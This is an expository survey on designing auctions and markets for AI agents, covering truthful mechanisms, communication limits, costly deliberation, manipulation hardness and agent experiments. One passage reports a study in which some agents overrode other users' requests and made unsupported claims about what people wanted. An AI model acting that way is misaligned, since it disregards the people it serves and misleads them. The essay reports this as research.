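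| Valuations | Best algorithm without incentives | Best truthful mechanism | No maximal-in-range rule can beat | No dominant-strategy rule can beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $\sqrt{m}$ | $m/\log m$ | $m/\log m$ | $m/\log m$ |
| Subadditive | 2 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $\sqrt{m}/\log m$ | $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$ |
| XOS | 1.58 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $\sqrt{m}/\log m$ | $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$ |
| Submodular | Just under 1.58 | $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | $\sqrt{m}/\log m$ | $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$ |
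| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 (VCG) | 1 | $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$ |

For general valuations with 10,000 items, the best algorithm has a ratio on the order of 100, and the best truthful mechanism has one on the order of 750. They therefore guarantee only roughly 1% and 0.13% of the best welfare, which is too little to reassure an operator. For XOS valuations, the ratios are 1.58 for the best algorithm and about 27 for the best truthful mechanism. This gap matters more because a ratio of 1.58 is a useful guarantee.

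The gap for general valuations also disappears when there are few agents. Selling everything as one lot achieves a ratio of $n$, and the slides of Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2026) for *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs* give the limit for algorithms that ignore incentives as the smaller of $n$ and order $\sqrt{m}$. With 50 agents and 10,000 items, a second-price auction for the whole lot therefore has about as good a worst-case guarantee as any practical algorithm. This is only weak evidence for selling in one lot, because the comparison covers only worst cases.

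Nobody has proved that ordinary truthfulness must worsen the approximation ratio this much. The limits in the table apply to maximal-in-range or dominant-strategy rules, and a truthful mechanism outside both groups could do better. Qiu and colleagues describe how little researchers know about this question. One proof shows that requiring truthfulness worsens the achievable ratio for two XOS agents. Another shows that with three or more agents, who may be subadditive or want a single bundle, no deterministic truthful mechanism can beat a ratio of $1 + \sqrt{3} \approx 2.73$, whereas an algorithm that ignores incentives achieves 2 when there are few agents. Qiu and colleagues show that when there are many agents, even algorithms that ignore incentives can't beat 3, so the 2.73 bound no longer shows a gap between them and truthful mechanisms.

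If the operator learns valuations only by asking what particular bundles are worth, maximal-in-range rules have the best ratios possible for any deterministic truthful mechanism, up to constants. Qiu and Weinberg derived equally sharp limits on computing time from a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT algorithms of OpenAI and Anthropic later refuted that hypothesis, so those limits no longer have support. Slightly weaker limits from earlier papers, such as $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ for general valuations, assume only that some problem in NP has no fast randomised algorithm, so the new algorithms don't affect them. The communication limits in the table don't need such an assumption.

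George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács proved the Nisan-Ronen conjecture in 2023, so scheduling is one of the few problems where we know for certain how much requiring truthfulness worsens the schedule. Their proof depends on cases that can be drawn as a graph, with machines as points and tasks as links.

Christodoulou and colleagues have since shown that the same kind of structure can help in auctions where each item is useful to only two particular agents, such as spare capacity on a line between two neighbouring sites. Such a market can be drawn as a graph, with agents as points and items as links. If the graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops, VCG needs only polynomial communication even for general valuations. An agent at the tip of a branch can use only one item, and it reports its value for that item to the next agent inward. That agent reports the best welfare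 for its whole branch with and without the item that connects it to the rest, and so on to the root. Each report is at most two numbers, although an agent with many neighbours may have a hard computation to do. If the graph has loops, a truthful mechanism still secures half of the best welfare for subadditive valuations. An operator who knows which agents can use which items should use that knowledge before accepting the ratios in the table.

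### When other agents may do anything

The contrast is greatest in the last row of the table, for gross substitutes. VCG finds the exact optimum with little communication and is truthful, though not in dominant strategies. Every deterministic mechanism that is truthful in dominant strategies and uses similar communication falls short of the optimum by a factor that grows with the number of items.

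This is because VCG saves communication here by asking questions in rounds, which lets agents react to each other's answers. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) gives the example of a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids in turn. The first bidder values the item at 10. The second follows a strange strategy, bidding 9 if the first bid is exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. The first bidder gains 1 by bidding honestly but 10 by bidding 11. Sealed bids would prevent this, but a sealed report of a full valuation can be exponentially long, so removing the rounds may also remove the communication savings.

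Dobzinski and colleagues proved that when agents have gross-substitutes valuations, a dominant-strategy mechanism needs exponential communication to find the exact optimum, even with two agents. They left open whether a mechanism could find a good approximation with much less communication. Qiu showed in October 2026 that it can't if the mechanism is deterministic, honest agents never lose by taking part, and the operator never pays them.

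In Dobzinski and colleagues' example, as in every mechanism that works in rounds, one player's later messages can depend on another's earlier ones. Suppose Alice can open with message X or Y, and her valuation calls for Y. If Bob's strategy treats her well after X and badly after Y, she would rather send X. A dominant-strategy truthful mechanism has to rule this out, either by guaranteeing Alice a good result from her honest message whatever Bob does, or by making Bob commit before he sees it. In both cases later messages can't depend much on earlier ones, so a good mechanism of this kind would yield a good one-round protocol.

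Qiu then describes a market in which one round isn't enough. Agents belong to groups, and each agent has an exponentially long list of bundles, some of which it values highly. Only one bundle on the list will matter, and exactly one agent in each group values it highly, but the agents don't know which bundle it is. In a single round they would have to describe nearly their whole lists, but a second round would let the operator name the bundle and ask who wants it.

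The difficult step is to show that first messages reveal enough to allocate these bundles well. Suppose an agent values the crucial bundle at 1, wins it and pays at most 1. A short first message can't rule out that the agent's value is 2. An agent with a value of 2 could imitate one with a value of 1 and gain at least 1, so it must gain about as much by being honest. By the contingent-strategy argument, it must be able to guarantee a gain of this order even if everyone else turns hostile after its first message. The operator can therefore tell from first messages alone who should get the crucial bundles, which contradicts the impossibility of doing so in one round.

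The theorem is asymptotic, and its numbers are small at realistic sizes. At 10,000 items $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$ is only about 2.6, ignoring constants, and the construction in the proof needs some 400 billion items before it applies. The result on exact optimisation matters more in practice. Randomness helps, but Qiu also shows that even with two agents and randomised rules, getting within 0.01% of the optimum can take exponential communication for valuations in a subclass of gross substitutes.

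This matters for AI agents because one that overreacts to a rival's opening message may follow a contingent strategy by accident. A hostile agent can also follow one deliberately to make honest bidding costly. Private messages to the operator are at best a partial defence, since the operator's next question to Bob may reveal what Alice said. Dobzinski and colleagues found a use for private channels only when each item has several copies.

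An operator who can't be sure how agents will behave should prefer rules under which an agent's outcome doesn't depend on how others react to its actions. Greedy rules with threshold payments qualify if all bids arrive together, as do Qiu and Weinberg's maximal-in-range rules, in which agents report all the relevant values at once. Posted prices qualify because nothing that happens after an agent's purchase can affect what it receives or pays. For identical units, where each additional unit is worth less to an agent, Dobzinski and colleagues give a dominant-strategy truthful mechanism that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum with little communication. In such a market, protecting against erratic agents reduces welfare very little.

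## Learning what owners want when thinking and communication are costly

VCG and the greedy rules rely on agents' reports, and even a posted price works only if an agent knows what it wants to buy. An owner choosing among 20 goods has 1,048,575 non-empty bundles to value. No owner can consider them all, and an agent can't report values that nobody has worked out. Aldridge sees market design as limited first by traders' rationality, then by speed, then by control over the order of transactions, and now by the number of dimensions that participants can report.

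### Bidding languages

A bidding language is a set of rules for writing a valuation in a short form. The basic bid states one bundle and its value. Any number of bids in an OR list can win as long as their bundles don't overlap, while at most one bid in an XOR list can win.

If an owner values each of 20 goods separately and adds up the values, 20 OR bids describe the whole valuation. XOR bids would take 1,048,575, because each bundle needs its own bid. But OR bids can't express that one good replaces another. Suppose a fourth owner in the slot market, D, needs only one slot and would pay 5 for either. With two OR bids of 5, D would owe 10 if it won both slots, while two XOR bids describe exactly what it wants.

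An operator can combine the strengths of both languages by inventing a token that only D can use. D then submits two OR bids of 5 each, one for "morning plus token" and one for "afternoon plus token". Only one of these bids can win because there is only one token. The operator's solver can treat the token as an ordinary item.

No language can describe every valuation briefly. Suppose there are 20 goods, and an owner values bundles of fewer than 10 goods at 0 and bundles of more than 10 at 1. Each bundle of exactly 10 can be worth either 0 or 1, independently of the others. There are 184,756 such bundles, so some of these valuations take at least 184,756 bits to describe in any language.

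### How much agents must communicate

Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that, in the worst case, finding the best allocation doesn't take much less information than learning the full valuations, even though the operator needs only the allocation.

Their argument needs only two agents. Take an even number $m$ of goods, and let $v$ be any valuation of the kind just described, with $m/2$ in place of 10. Define a partner valuation $v^*$, under which a bundle is worth 1 minus the value $v$ assigns to the bundle of all the other goods. If one agent has $v$ and the other has $v^*$, every way of dividing the goods between them gives a welfare of exactly 1.

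Now take a different valuation $u$ with its own partner $u^*$, and suppose the pair $(v, v^*)$ and the pair $(u, u^*)$ produce identical conversations with the operator. Each agent's messages depend only on its own valuation and on what it has heard so far. The mixed pairs $(v, u^*)$ and $(u, v^*)$ must therefore produce the same conversation too, and the operator must choose the same allocation for both. If that allocation gives bundle $S$ to the first agent, the welfare of the two mixed pairs adds up to

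$$\big[v(S) + 1 - u(S)\big] + \big[u(S) + 1 - v(S)\big] = 2.$$

But $v$ and $u$ differ on some bundle, so one mixed pair can reach a welfare of 2, and the other can reach at least 1 by giving everything to one agent. The maximum welfares of the two pairs therefore add up to at least 3, so the operator has made a mistake in at least one case. To avoid this, each valuation must lead to a different conversation, which requires at least one bit of communication for each bundle of size $m/2$.

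| Goods | Bits needed in the worst case | Amount of data | Time to work out the answers at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 184,756 | 23 kilobytes | 2 days |
| 30 | 155 million | 19 megabytes | 5 years |
| 40 | 138 billion | 17 gigabytes | 4,400 years |

With 30 goods, AI agents can send the 19 megabytes in a moment, but someone has to work out the answers first, and that becomes a problem long before sending them does. Real valuations usually have far more structure than the ones behind this figure, and an operator can exploit that by asking questions.

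### Value queries, demand queries and iterative auctions

In a value query, the operator asks what one bundle is worth. In a demand query, the operator quotes a price for every item and asks which bundle the agent would buy. Demand queries can be far more informative. Suppose there are 20 goods, and only one bundle of exactly 10 is worth 1 to the owner, while the other bundles of 10 are worth 0. Smaller bundles are worth 0 and larger ones 1. An operator using value queries may have to ask about nearly all 184,756 bundles of 10 to find the one worth 1. A single demand query with a price of 0.095 on every item finds it, because that bundle costs 0.95 and leaves a gain of 0.05, while any larger bundle costs at least 1.045 and all other bundles are worth 0.

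Demand queries can also replace value queries. To find B's value for the morning slot, the operator can offer it at 4, then at 8, then at 6, and so on, halving the range with each answer. But to answer a demand query, the agent must find the best bundle to buy, which can be an NP-hard problem.

An iterative auction is a series of such questions. In the slot market, the operator might start both prices at 0 and raise each by 1 as long as more than one agent wants the slot. A asks for both slots until the prices reach 5 each, a total of 10, when it has nothing to gain and drops out. B then gets the morning and C the afternoon, which is the best allocation. B only had to know that the morning was worth more than 5, not that it was worth exactly 6.

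Prices for single items can't always lead the winners to buy and the losers to decline. Suppose three agents each want a different pair out of three goods and value it at 1. If one agent wins goods 1 and 2, nobody takes good 3, so its price must be 0. Each loser wants good 3 and one of the other two goods, so goods 1 and 2 must cost at least 1 each to keep the losers from buying. But then the winner would pay at least 2 for a pair worth 1. In such cases the operator has to price whole bundles, sometimes differently for different agents. Nisan and Segal showed that any procedure that finds the best allocation must also reveal enough information to construct prices that support it.

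In 2018, Gianluca Brero, Benjamin Lubin and Sven Seuken used machine learning to choose which questions to ask. In their design, the operator fits a model to each agent's answers so far and computes the allocation that would be best if the models were right. It then asks each agent for the value of the bundle it would receive in that allocation, so the questions concentrate on bundles that might win. Because the operator asks in rounds, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

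### When finding out one's own value has a cost

So far, we have assumed that an agent can answer any question it is asked. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, describe a delivery company bidding for one more delivery. The company has from Friday evening to Monday morning to work out what the job would cost, which requires planning its vehicles' routes with and without the extra stop. Both planning problems are NP-complete. They call an agent deliberative if it must compute or gather information to learn its preferences, has limited resources for doing so, and chooses carefully how to use them.

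Deliberation can reveal existing value or create new value. A buyer who investigates whether a painting is a forgery learns about the value it already had. The delivery company creates value by planning, since a job is worth more to it once it has found a better route.

Even for a single item, the right amount of thought depends on the other bidders. Suppose an item is worth 0 or 10 to an owner with equal chance, and learning which costs 1. In a second-price auction, an agent that doesn't learn should bid the average, 5. If the highest rival bid is $b$, it gains $5 - b$ when $b$ is below 5 and nothing otherwise. An agent that learns bids 10 half of the time and 0 the other half, so its expected gain is

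$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 - b) - 1 = 4 - \tfrac{b}{2}.$$

| Highest rival bid | Expected gain without learning | Expected gain with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.5 |

Examining the item is worthwhile only if the rival bid is between 2 and 8. Below 2, the item is so cheap that the agent should buy it without examining it, and above 8 it is too expensive to be worth examining.

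The agent therefore has a reason to study its rival first. If it believes that the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, learning its own value immediately gives an expected gain of 1.50. If it knew the rival's bid before deciding whether to learn, its expected gain would be 1.70, so that information is worth up to 0.20 to it. Larson and Sandholm use the term "strategic deliberation" for an agent's use of its own resources to work out another agent's valuation, and they found cases of it in every common type of auction they studied.

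If two such agents meet, the auction is no longer strategically simple, because whether one should learn depends on whether the other does. An agent that learns bids either 0 or 10, both outside the range where learning is worthwhile, so its rival should not pay to learn. An agent that doesn't learn bids 5, so its rival should learn. There are two equilibria without randomisation, and in each of them exactly one agent learns. That agent gains 1.50 on average and the other gains 2.50, so each would prefer the other to learn.

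Each of these equilibria gives a welfare of 6.50 after the cost of learning, the most that any arrangement can achieve. This is because VCG, which for one item is the second-price auction, ties an agent's gain to total welfare, so an agent that correctly predicts what the others will do also has the right incentive to invest in information. This prediction is hard for two copies of the same model, which will tend to reason alike. If they can't coordinate, the natural equilibrium is for each to learn with probability 0.6, and welfare falls to 5.90.

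### An impossibility theorem and a way around it

It would be convenient to have rules under which agents needn't think about each other's values at all. Larson and Sandholm, in *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, proved in 2005 that no mechanism has all of these properties for every possible set of deliberative agents:

- the operator takes no part in how agents work out their preferences;
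- in equilibrium, no agent spends resources on finding out another's preferences;
- in equilibrium, no agent acts in a way that would convince the others that its true preferences are impossible, for example by claiming a value higher than any it could have;
- each agent can affect the outcome in at least some circumstances.

They added the last condition because a lottery that ignores all bids trivially has the other three properties.

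The proof constructs a case with two agents. Agent 1 can learn its own value with almost no effort. Agent 2 needs a lot of effort to learn its own value but less to study agent 1's. Agent 2 wants to know agent 1's value first, because if that value is high, agent 2 will lose and any effort spent on its own value is wasted. If the rules keep agent 1's value hidden, agent 2 has a reason to study it. If the rules reveal it as the auction proceeds, agent 1 has a reason to always signal a high value, so that agent 2 gives up without working out its own.

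The theorem guarantees the problem only for some sets of agents. Larson and Sandholm expect strategic deliberation mainly where agents differ in their ability to deliberate, as they probably would in a market with both large and small AI models. They consider the condition against misleading behaviour too basic to weaken, and suggest instead that the operator could learn a little about agents' costs of deliberation and guide who thinks about what, or that agents that can compute easily could act as paid experts for the rest.

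Another way out is to assume that agents can study only their own values, and so cannot spy on each other. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, made this assumption for the sale of one good to agents whose values are independent. Earlier mechanisms for deliberative agents, some derived from VCG, had worked only in equilibrium, and neither second-price nor ascending auctions gave agents a dominant strategy. Thompson and Leyton-Brown proved that sequential posted prices do. The operator approaches agents one at a time with a price, and an agent that refuses gets no second offer.

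An agent offered a posted price faces a problem it can solve alone, because its price doesn't depend on what others do, it learns nothing about its own value from receiving the offer, and it doesn't care who gets the good if it refuses. A converse has also been proved for some sets of agents: posted prices can achieve any outcome in dominant strategies that another auction can, provided that auction uses no randomness and charges losers nothing.

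Posted prices also solve the coordination problem between the two agents above. The operator can offer the item to one agent at 5, which makes learning worthwhile. If that agent refuses, the operator offers it to the other at 1.90, which is low enough to accept without learning. Welfare is 6.50, and neither agent has to guess whether the other is thinking. The operator needs some idea of the agents' values and costs to choose these prices, but even offering the item at 5 both times would give welfare of 6, still slightly more than in the auction where both agents randomise.

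### Where the revelation principle fails

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only mechanisms in which agents honestly report all their private information at the start, but its proof assumes that the operator's calculations and the agents' messages use no resources.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm challenged both parts of the principle in 2004. They showed that replacing a single report with several steps can reduce communication and computation from exponential to linear. For example, suppose one agent knows which bundle of 20 goods matters, while a second knows how much its owner values each bundle. In a single step, the second agent has to report over a million values, but if the first agent names the bundle beforehand, the second has to report only one.

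They also found that insisting on honesty can make the operator worse off. In some of their settings, the best truthful mechanism requires the operator to solve an NP-complete problem. They constructed an untruthful mechanism that shifts this problem to an agent. If the agent has unlimited computing power, it finds the lie or action that suits it best, and the outcome is the same as under the truthful mechanism. If it can't solve the problem, the outcome is strictly better for the operator. A shop with complicated discounts benefits similarly, because customers who can't work out the cheapest combination pay more. An operator who cares about owners' welfare has reason to be wary, since the gain may come at the expense of the owner with the weakest agent.

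*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) develops a general theory of games in which each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on both the program's output and its complexity, such as its running time. In the opening example, a player sees a large number and earns $2 for correctly saying whether it is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, or gets $1 for giving up. Under standard game theory, the player should give the correct answer however long the number is. But a sensible player gives up once the calculation costs more than the extra dollar.

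The revelation principle doesn't hold in such games, partly because a direct report can make lying cheaper. Suppose a data centre's operator wants to give a discount of 1 to university groups but can't tell them from companies. It offers the discount to anyone who completes a certain calculation, which costs a university 0.50 because it has idle machines and costs a company 2, so only universities will do it. In the direct version, each agent states which kind of owner it has and the operator performs the calculation on its behalf. A company can now claim to be a university and collect the discount for nothing. Larson and Sandholm preserve a form of the principle by charging each agent what its calculations would have cost, but this works only if the operator already knows those costs.

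A game can have no equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs. Halpern and Pass consider rock-paper-scissors in which a player loses 1 from their payoff for making a fixed choice and 2 for making a random one. Before these deductions, a random choice never does better than the best fixed reply to the rival's strategy. Its deduction is larger, so no player randomises in equilibrium. But if both choices are fixed, at least one player can gain by switching, so no equilibrium exists. They also prove that equilibria exist under natural conditions, such as no deduction for randomising, which is a reasonable assumption for software.

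Thompson and Leyton-Brown recovered a version of the revelation principle in which the operator tells each agent what to investigate and asks it to report the finding. Any result that is possible in dominant strategies is also possible with honest reports of this kind. But they consider such mechanisms impractical, because the operator would have to know exactly how every agent thinks and at what cost. This version of the principle helps prove what mechanisms can't do, as in their theorem on posted prices, but someone building a market still needs to ask questions in a sensible order.

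### Letting owners say it in their own words

AI agents change how much thinking and communicating owners must do, because owners can describe what they want in ordinary language and let the agent answer the market's questions. Owners won't necessarily use agents to make better decisions. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend on how each user trades off decision quality against effort.

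*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* tested the idea in a simulated market for home services, where each customer had hidden weights on six attributes of a provider. Some jobs, such as mounting a television, fitted a standard form better than others, such as repairing a historic staircase. Free text produced better matches than forms for both kinds of job. The researchers had expected follow-up questions to make the biggest difference, but most of the benefit came from the language model extracting more from the customer's original text than a rule-based program could. They acknowledge that better prompts might have made the questions more useful.

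The same simulation shows how agents' messages can overload a market. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss. These figures depend on the simulation's setup, but the mechanism is plausible because each request takes the sender little effort and uses up the receiver's capacity.

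The essay also recounts an experiment by Benjamin Manning, Gili Rusak and John Horton in which people wrote a few paragraphs about what they wanted in a job and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, the effort they put into ranking levelled off and their choices became less stable. A language model working from the paragraphs could assess each additional option at almost no cost. However, a theoretical paper by Annie Liang found that when many dimensions of a person matter, meeting two people is better than searching through infinitely many AI representations, because the errors in the representations outweigh the benefit of having more to choose from.

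All of this assumes that owners have preferences to describe. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should also help people construct them. It distinguishes features that a reader can specify in a search, such as a book's genre or whether there is an audiobook, from features of the reading experience, such as a plot about mistaken identity. It then tests agents on 100 simulated users for each kind of product. Each user starts with a list of search features that falls just short of identifying the ideal item, and later chooses using its final preferences and the agent's report. This is more realistic than a test in which the user knows everything from the start, though a language model still plays the user. For an operator, helping owners construct preferences also means that an agent's honest early answers may change later because the owner has learned something.

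One shared agent sometimes combines people's wishes better than a personal agent for each of them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, groups did worse when each user had an agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. Blocking agents from placing a food order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running them again. Where owners want the same overall result, one shared agent that questions them all may be preferable. Owners with conflicting interests have more reason to hide their limits from a shared agent, so the finding doesn't carry over to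 rival bidders.

### Project Swap

The clearest evidence on how well agents understand real owners comes from Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then negotiated trades for each of them with other people's agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy.

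Participants also ranked 10 books by interest so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their owners. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though the typical agent ordered about 27 of the 45 pairs correctly, about five more than chance.

As a rough estimate, if an owner's values and the agent's estimates both follow bell curves, agreement on 61% of pairs implies a correlation of about 0.34 between them. An agent free to pick any of the ten books would then improve on a random choice by only about a third as much as the owner's favourite would. People's rankings of books they haven't read are unreliable, so part of the disagreement may come from the rankings rather than the agent.

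The agents traded well with what they knew. The market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their owners, and the obvious remedy is a better interview. Bargaining accounted for much less of the shortfall. When Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did, much as in Project Deal. An owner who wants a better deal can therefore expect some help from a stronger model, but little from telling the agent to be tougher.

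The participants were employees of the company that makes the model, and they were giving away books, so a misunderstanding did them little harm. Books are also a hard test because people find it difficult to describe their taste in them. An agent buying processor time, by contrast, could learn much of what it needs from its owner's job records.

### Agents that answer an auction's questions

An agent that only partly knows what its owner wants can use its guesses to answer queries in the iterative auctions described earlier, consulting the owner only when necessary. David Huang, Francisco Marmolejo-Cossío, Edwin Lock and David Parkes proposed several such designs in 2025, in which a language model reads the owner's answers in ordinary language and an older learning algorithm turns them into a list of bundles with values. In simulated auctions, their best design reached nearly efficient allocations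 with a fifth as many questions as the older algorithm needed alone.

The slot market shows which questions are worth an owner's time. If A's agent wrongly guesses that the pair is worth 14, it wins under VCG and pays 13, so A's owner loses 3 and welfare falls from 13 to 10. If it wrongly guesses 6 or 12, nothing changes, because A is outbid either way. All that matters about A is whether the pair is worth more than 13. In the ascending auction, an agent that is confident the value lies between 8 and 12 can keep bidding until the two prices add up to 8 before it has to ask its owner. An operator can help by announcing prices early and leaving time for such questions, whereas in a sealed auction every agent has to guess in advance what it will need to know.

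### Owners who misinform their own agents

An agent that asks good questions is useful only if its owner answers honestly. Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan showed in 2022 that owners may gain by lying to their own agents. In the repeated auctions they studied, each owner declares a value to an agent, which then uses a low-regret algorithm such as Hedge to learn how to bid. Owners can have an incentive to lie to their agents in second-price auctions, even though bidding honestly is a dominant strategy there. In pay-your-bid auctions, telling the agent the truth is a dominant strategy for the owner, although honest bidding is usually a mistake.

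Once the stronger agent in a second-price auction always bids above anything its rival might bid, the rival earns zero whatever it bids. The feedback to the rival's learning algorithm then doesn't favor bids near its declared value over much lower ones, so its bids stay spread out. The winner pays the rival's bid, which on average is below the rival's declared value.

Suppose two owners value an item at 10 and 8, and the losing agent's bids end up spread evenly between 0 and its declared value. If both owners are honest, the first wins and pays 4 on average. But if the second owner declares 12, its agent wins, pays 5 on average and gains 3 per round for its owner. The item then goes to the owner who values it less, which lowers welfare by 2, and the first owner has a reason to exaggerate as well. In a pay-your-bid auction, by contrast, the losing agent's bids push the winner's agent to bid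 about as much as the loser's declared value. The result resembles a second-price auction between the declared values, so an owner can't gain by lying.

In a companion paper the same year, Kolumbus and Nisan extended the analysis to other repeated games and found that owners generally have incentives to misreport to their learning agents. The outcomes can differ greatly from what standard analysis of the underlying game predicts. Proving that a mechanism is truthful for bidders therefore isn't enough to ensure that owners report truthfully when learning software bids for them. A simple remedy in a second-price auction is for the operator to offer owners a non-learning agent that bids exactly the value they state.

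## Keeping bids honest when agents have limited computation

An operator can offer owners an agent that bids the value they state, but usually can't stop them from using their own agents. A proof that honesty is optimal helps only if those agents act on it, and some practical rules, such as greedy allocation with VCG-style payments, have no such proof. The operator can rely on profitable lies being too hard to find, or choose rules under which even a weak reasoner can see that honesty is best.

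### Relying on lies being hard to find

The idea of preventing manipulation by making it hard to compute comes from voting theory. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and never rewards a dishonest vote, then one voter's top choice always wins. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick found a rule whose winner is quick to compute but for which finding a dishonest vote that helps is NP-complete, even for a voter who knows everyone else's votes. The rule scores candidates by the head-to-head contests they win and lose, and breaks ties by the scores of the opponents they beat. A voter could try every possible ranking, but with 20 candidates there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rankings.

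Markets can use payments to make honesty optimal, so they have less need of such a shield. The need returns when VCG is too slow and the operator has to settle for an approximate allocation. Nisan and Ronen designed their second-chance mechanism for this case. It exploits the fact that under VCG-style payments, an agent's only reason to lie is to steer the flawed algorithm to a better allocation. The mechanism works as follows:

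1. The operator publishes its allocation algorithm and a time limit.
2. Each agent reports a valuation and may add an "appeal", a program that takes everyone's reports and returns an altered set to try instead.
3. The operator runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the output of each appeal.
4. It picks the resulting allocation with the highest total value according to the original reports.
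5. It charges VCG-style payments for that allocation.

In the slot market, the greedy rule gives A both slots for a welfare of 10, and C could profit by bidding 8 instead of 7. Under the second-chance mechanism, C reports 7 and submits an appeal that changes its bid to 8. With the appeal, the algorithm serves B and C. That allocation is worth 13 according to the original reports, so the operator chooses it. C pays 4 and B pays 3, as under VCG. B gains 3 without searching, so agents have some incentive to leave the search to others.

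A lie can hurt the agent that tells it, by leading the algorithm to a worse allocation or by making the operator judge allocations against a false valuation. An appeal lets the agent test the same lie without these risks. Nisan and Ronen call an action "feasibly dominant" if the agent knows of no situation in which it would have preferred another. In their example, Alice submits a program to play chess for her. Nobody knows the best way to play chess, but her program is feasibly dominant if she knows of no opposing program against which she would rather have submitted a different one.

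An honest report with a suitable appeal is provably feasibly dominant for an agent that looks for flaws only in the operator's algorithm, provided the time limit is at least proportional to the time the agent spends looking. If the agent also studies the appeals its rivals might submit, the limit must be roughly the square of that time, or about a trillion steps for a search of a million. An agent that knows which appeals are typical may still gain by lying to make those appeals work better.

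Nisan and Ronen had not tested the mechanism and expected bidders to need special tools to write appeals. Current AI agents can write these programs themselves, which makes the idea more practical than it was in 2007, but the operator now has to run strangers' code safely.

A bolder proposal treats agents' failures to lie perfectly as a benefit. In *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, Othman and Sandholm call a mechanism manipulation-optimal if it matches the best truthful mechanism when agents lie perfectly and does strictly better whenever they don't. In their example, taken from Conitzer and Sandholm's work on shifting hard problems to agents, a manager needs a team. A team of strangers is worth 1 to the manager, while a team of friends is worth 0 to the manager and 2 to the human resources director. Some managers also strongly prefer one kind of team, which makes it worth another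 3 to them.

Under the best truthful rule, a manager with no such preference gets strangers, for a total of 1, because otherwise the manager would claim to prefer strangers. The manipulable rule assigns friends to this manager, unless the manager claims to prefer strangers and names a team in which no two people are friends. Finding such a team in a large firm is NP-hard. A manager who finds one gets it and the total is still 1, but if the manager fails, the total rises to 2.

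Othman and Sandholm also proved that such mechanisms are rare. None exists if an agent has two possible valuations whose best lies, $a$ and $b$, lead to different outcomes. Suppose an agent whose best lie is $a$ tells $b$ by mistake. The agent does no better, so total welfare can rise only if the other agents' combined welfare is higher under $b$ than under $a$. For the reverse mistake to raise total welfare, their combined welfare would have to be higher under $a$ than under $b$, and both can't be true. In a pay-your-bid auction, the best lie differs for nearly every value, so an operator can't count on bidders' mistakes to raise welfare.

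### Why difficulty is a weak shield

Hardness results concern the worst case, as Nisan and Ronen point out, and useful lies may be easy to find in typical cases. With five candidates, a voter has only 120 rankings to check. In 2008, Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Nisan proved that random lies sometimes work in elections with three candidates and random votes, under any rule that treats the candidates alike and is not close to a dictatorship. The chance that a random lie by a random voter succeeds shrinks only polynomially as the number of voters grows. That chance may still be small in a large election, but software can test many lies.

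Profitable lies can be much easier to find in a market. Under the greedy rule with VCG-style payments, C gains 3 from any bid above 7.07. If C's agent picked a bid at random between 0 and 14, it would make this gain almost half the time.

An agent that can't find the best lie may tell the truth, but it may also tell a lie that leaves it worse off. The matching experiment by Hoshino and colleagues found both outcomes. Under the Boston rule, which that city once used to assign pupils to schools, each school permanently accepts applicants who ranked it first before it considers anyone else. An applicant whose favorite school is too popular can therefore do better by ranking another school first. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could see everyone's preferences, often lied under this rule and tended to get better places by doing so. Under a more complicated rule where lying helps only occasionally,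 the same models lied less, but their lies often left them worse off.

Relying on the difficulty of manipulation also favours owners of stronger agents. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez made a similar objection to the Boston rule, under which honest families lose school places to strategic ones. In an agent market, the advantage would go to whoever can pay for the longest search. The protection also weakens with each new generation of models, even if the operator never changes the rules. The second-chance mechanism is less vulnerable to these objections because it lets agents use a successful search to raise total welfare without lying.

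### Making honesty obvious

The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard than truthfulness in 2017. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where an agent could first depart from honesty, the worst outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. If $u$ is the agent's gain and $h$ is the point it has reached, this means

$$\min_{\text{others' play}} u(\text{honest} \mid h) \;\ge\; \max_{\text{others' play}} u(\text{departure} \mid h).$$

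Suppose B competes only for the morning slot, which its owner values at 6. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until one bidder remains, and bidders who leave can't return.

| Decision | Worst outcome of honesty | Best outcome of departing |
|---|---|---|
| Clock at 4: stay or leave | Stay, then leave at 6: 0 | Leave now: 0 |
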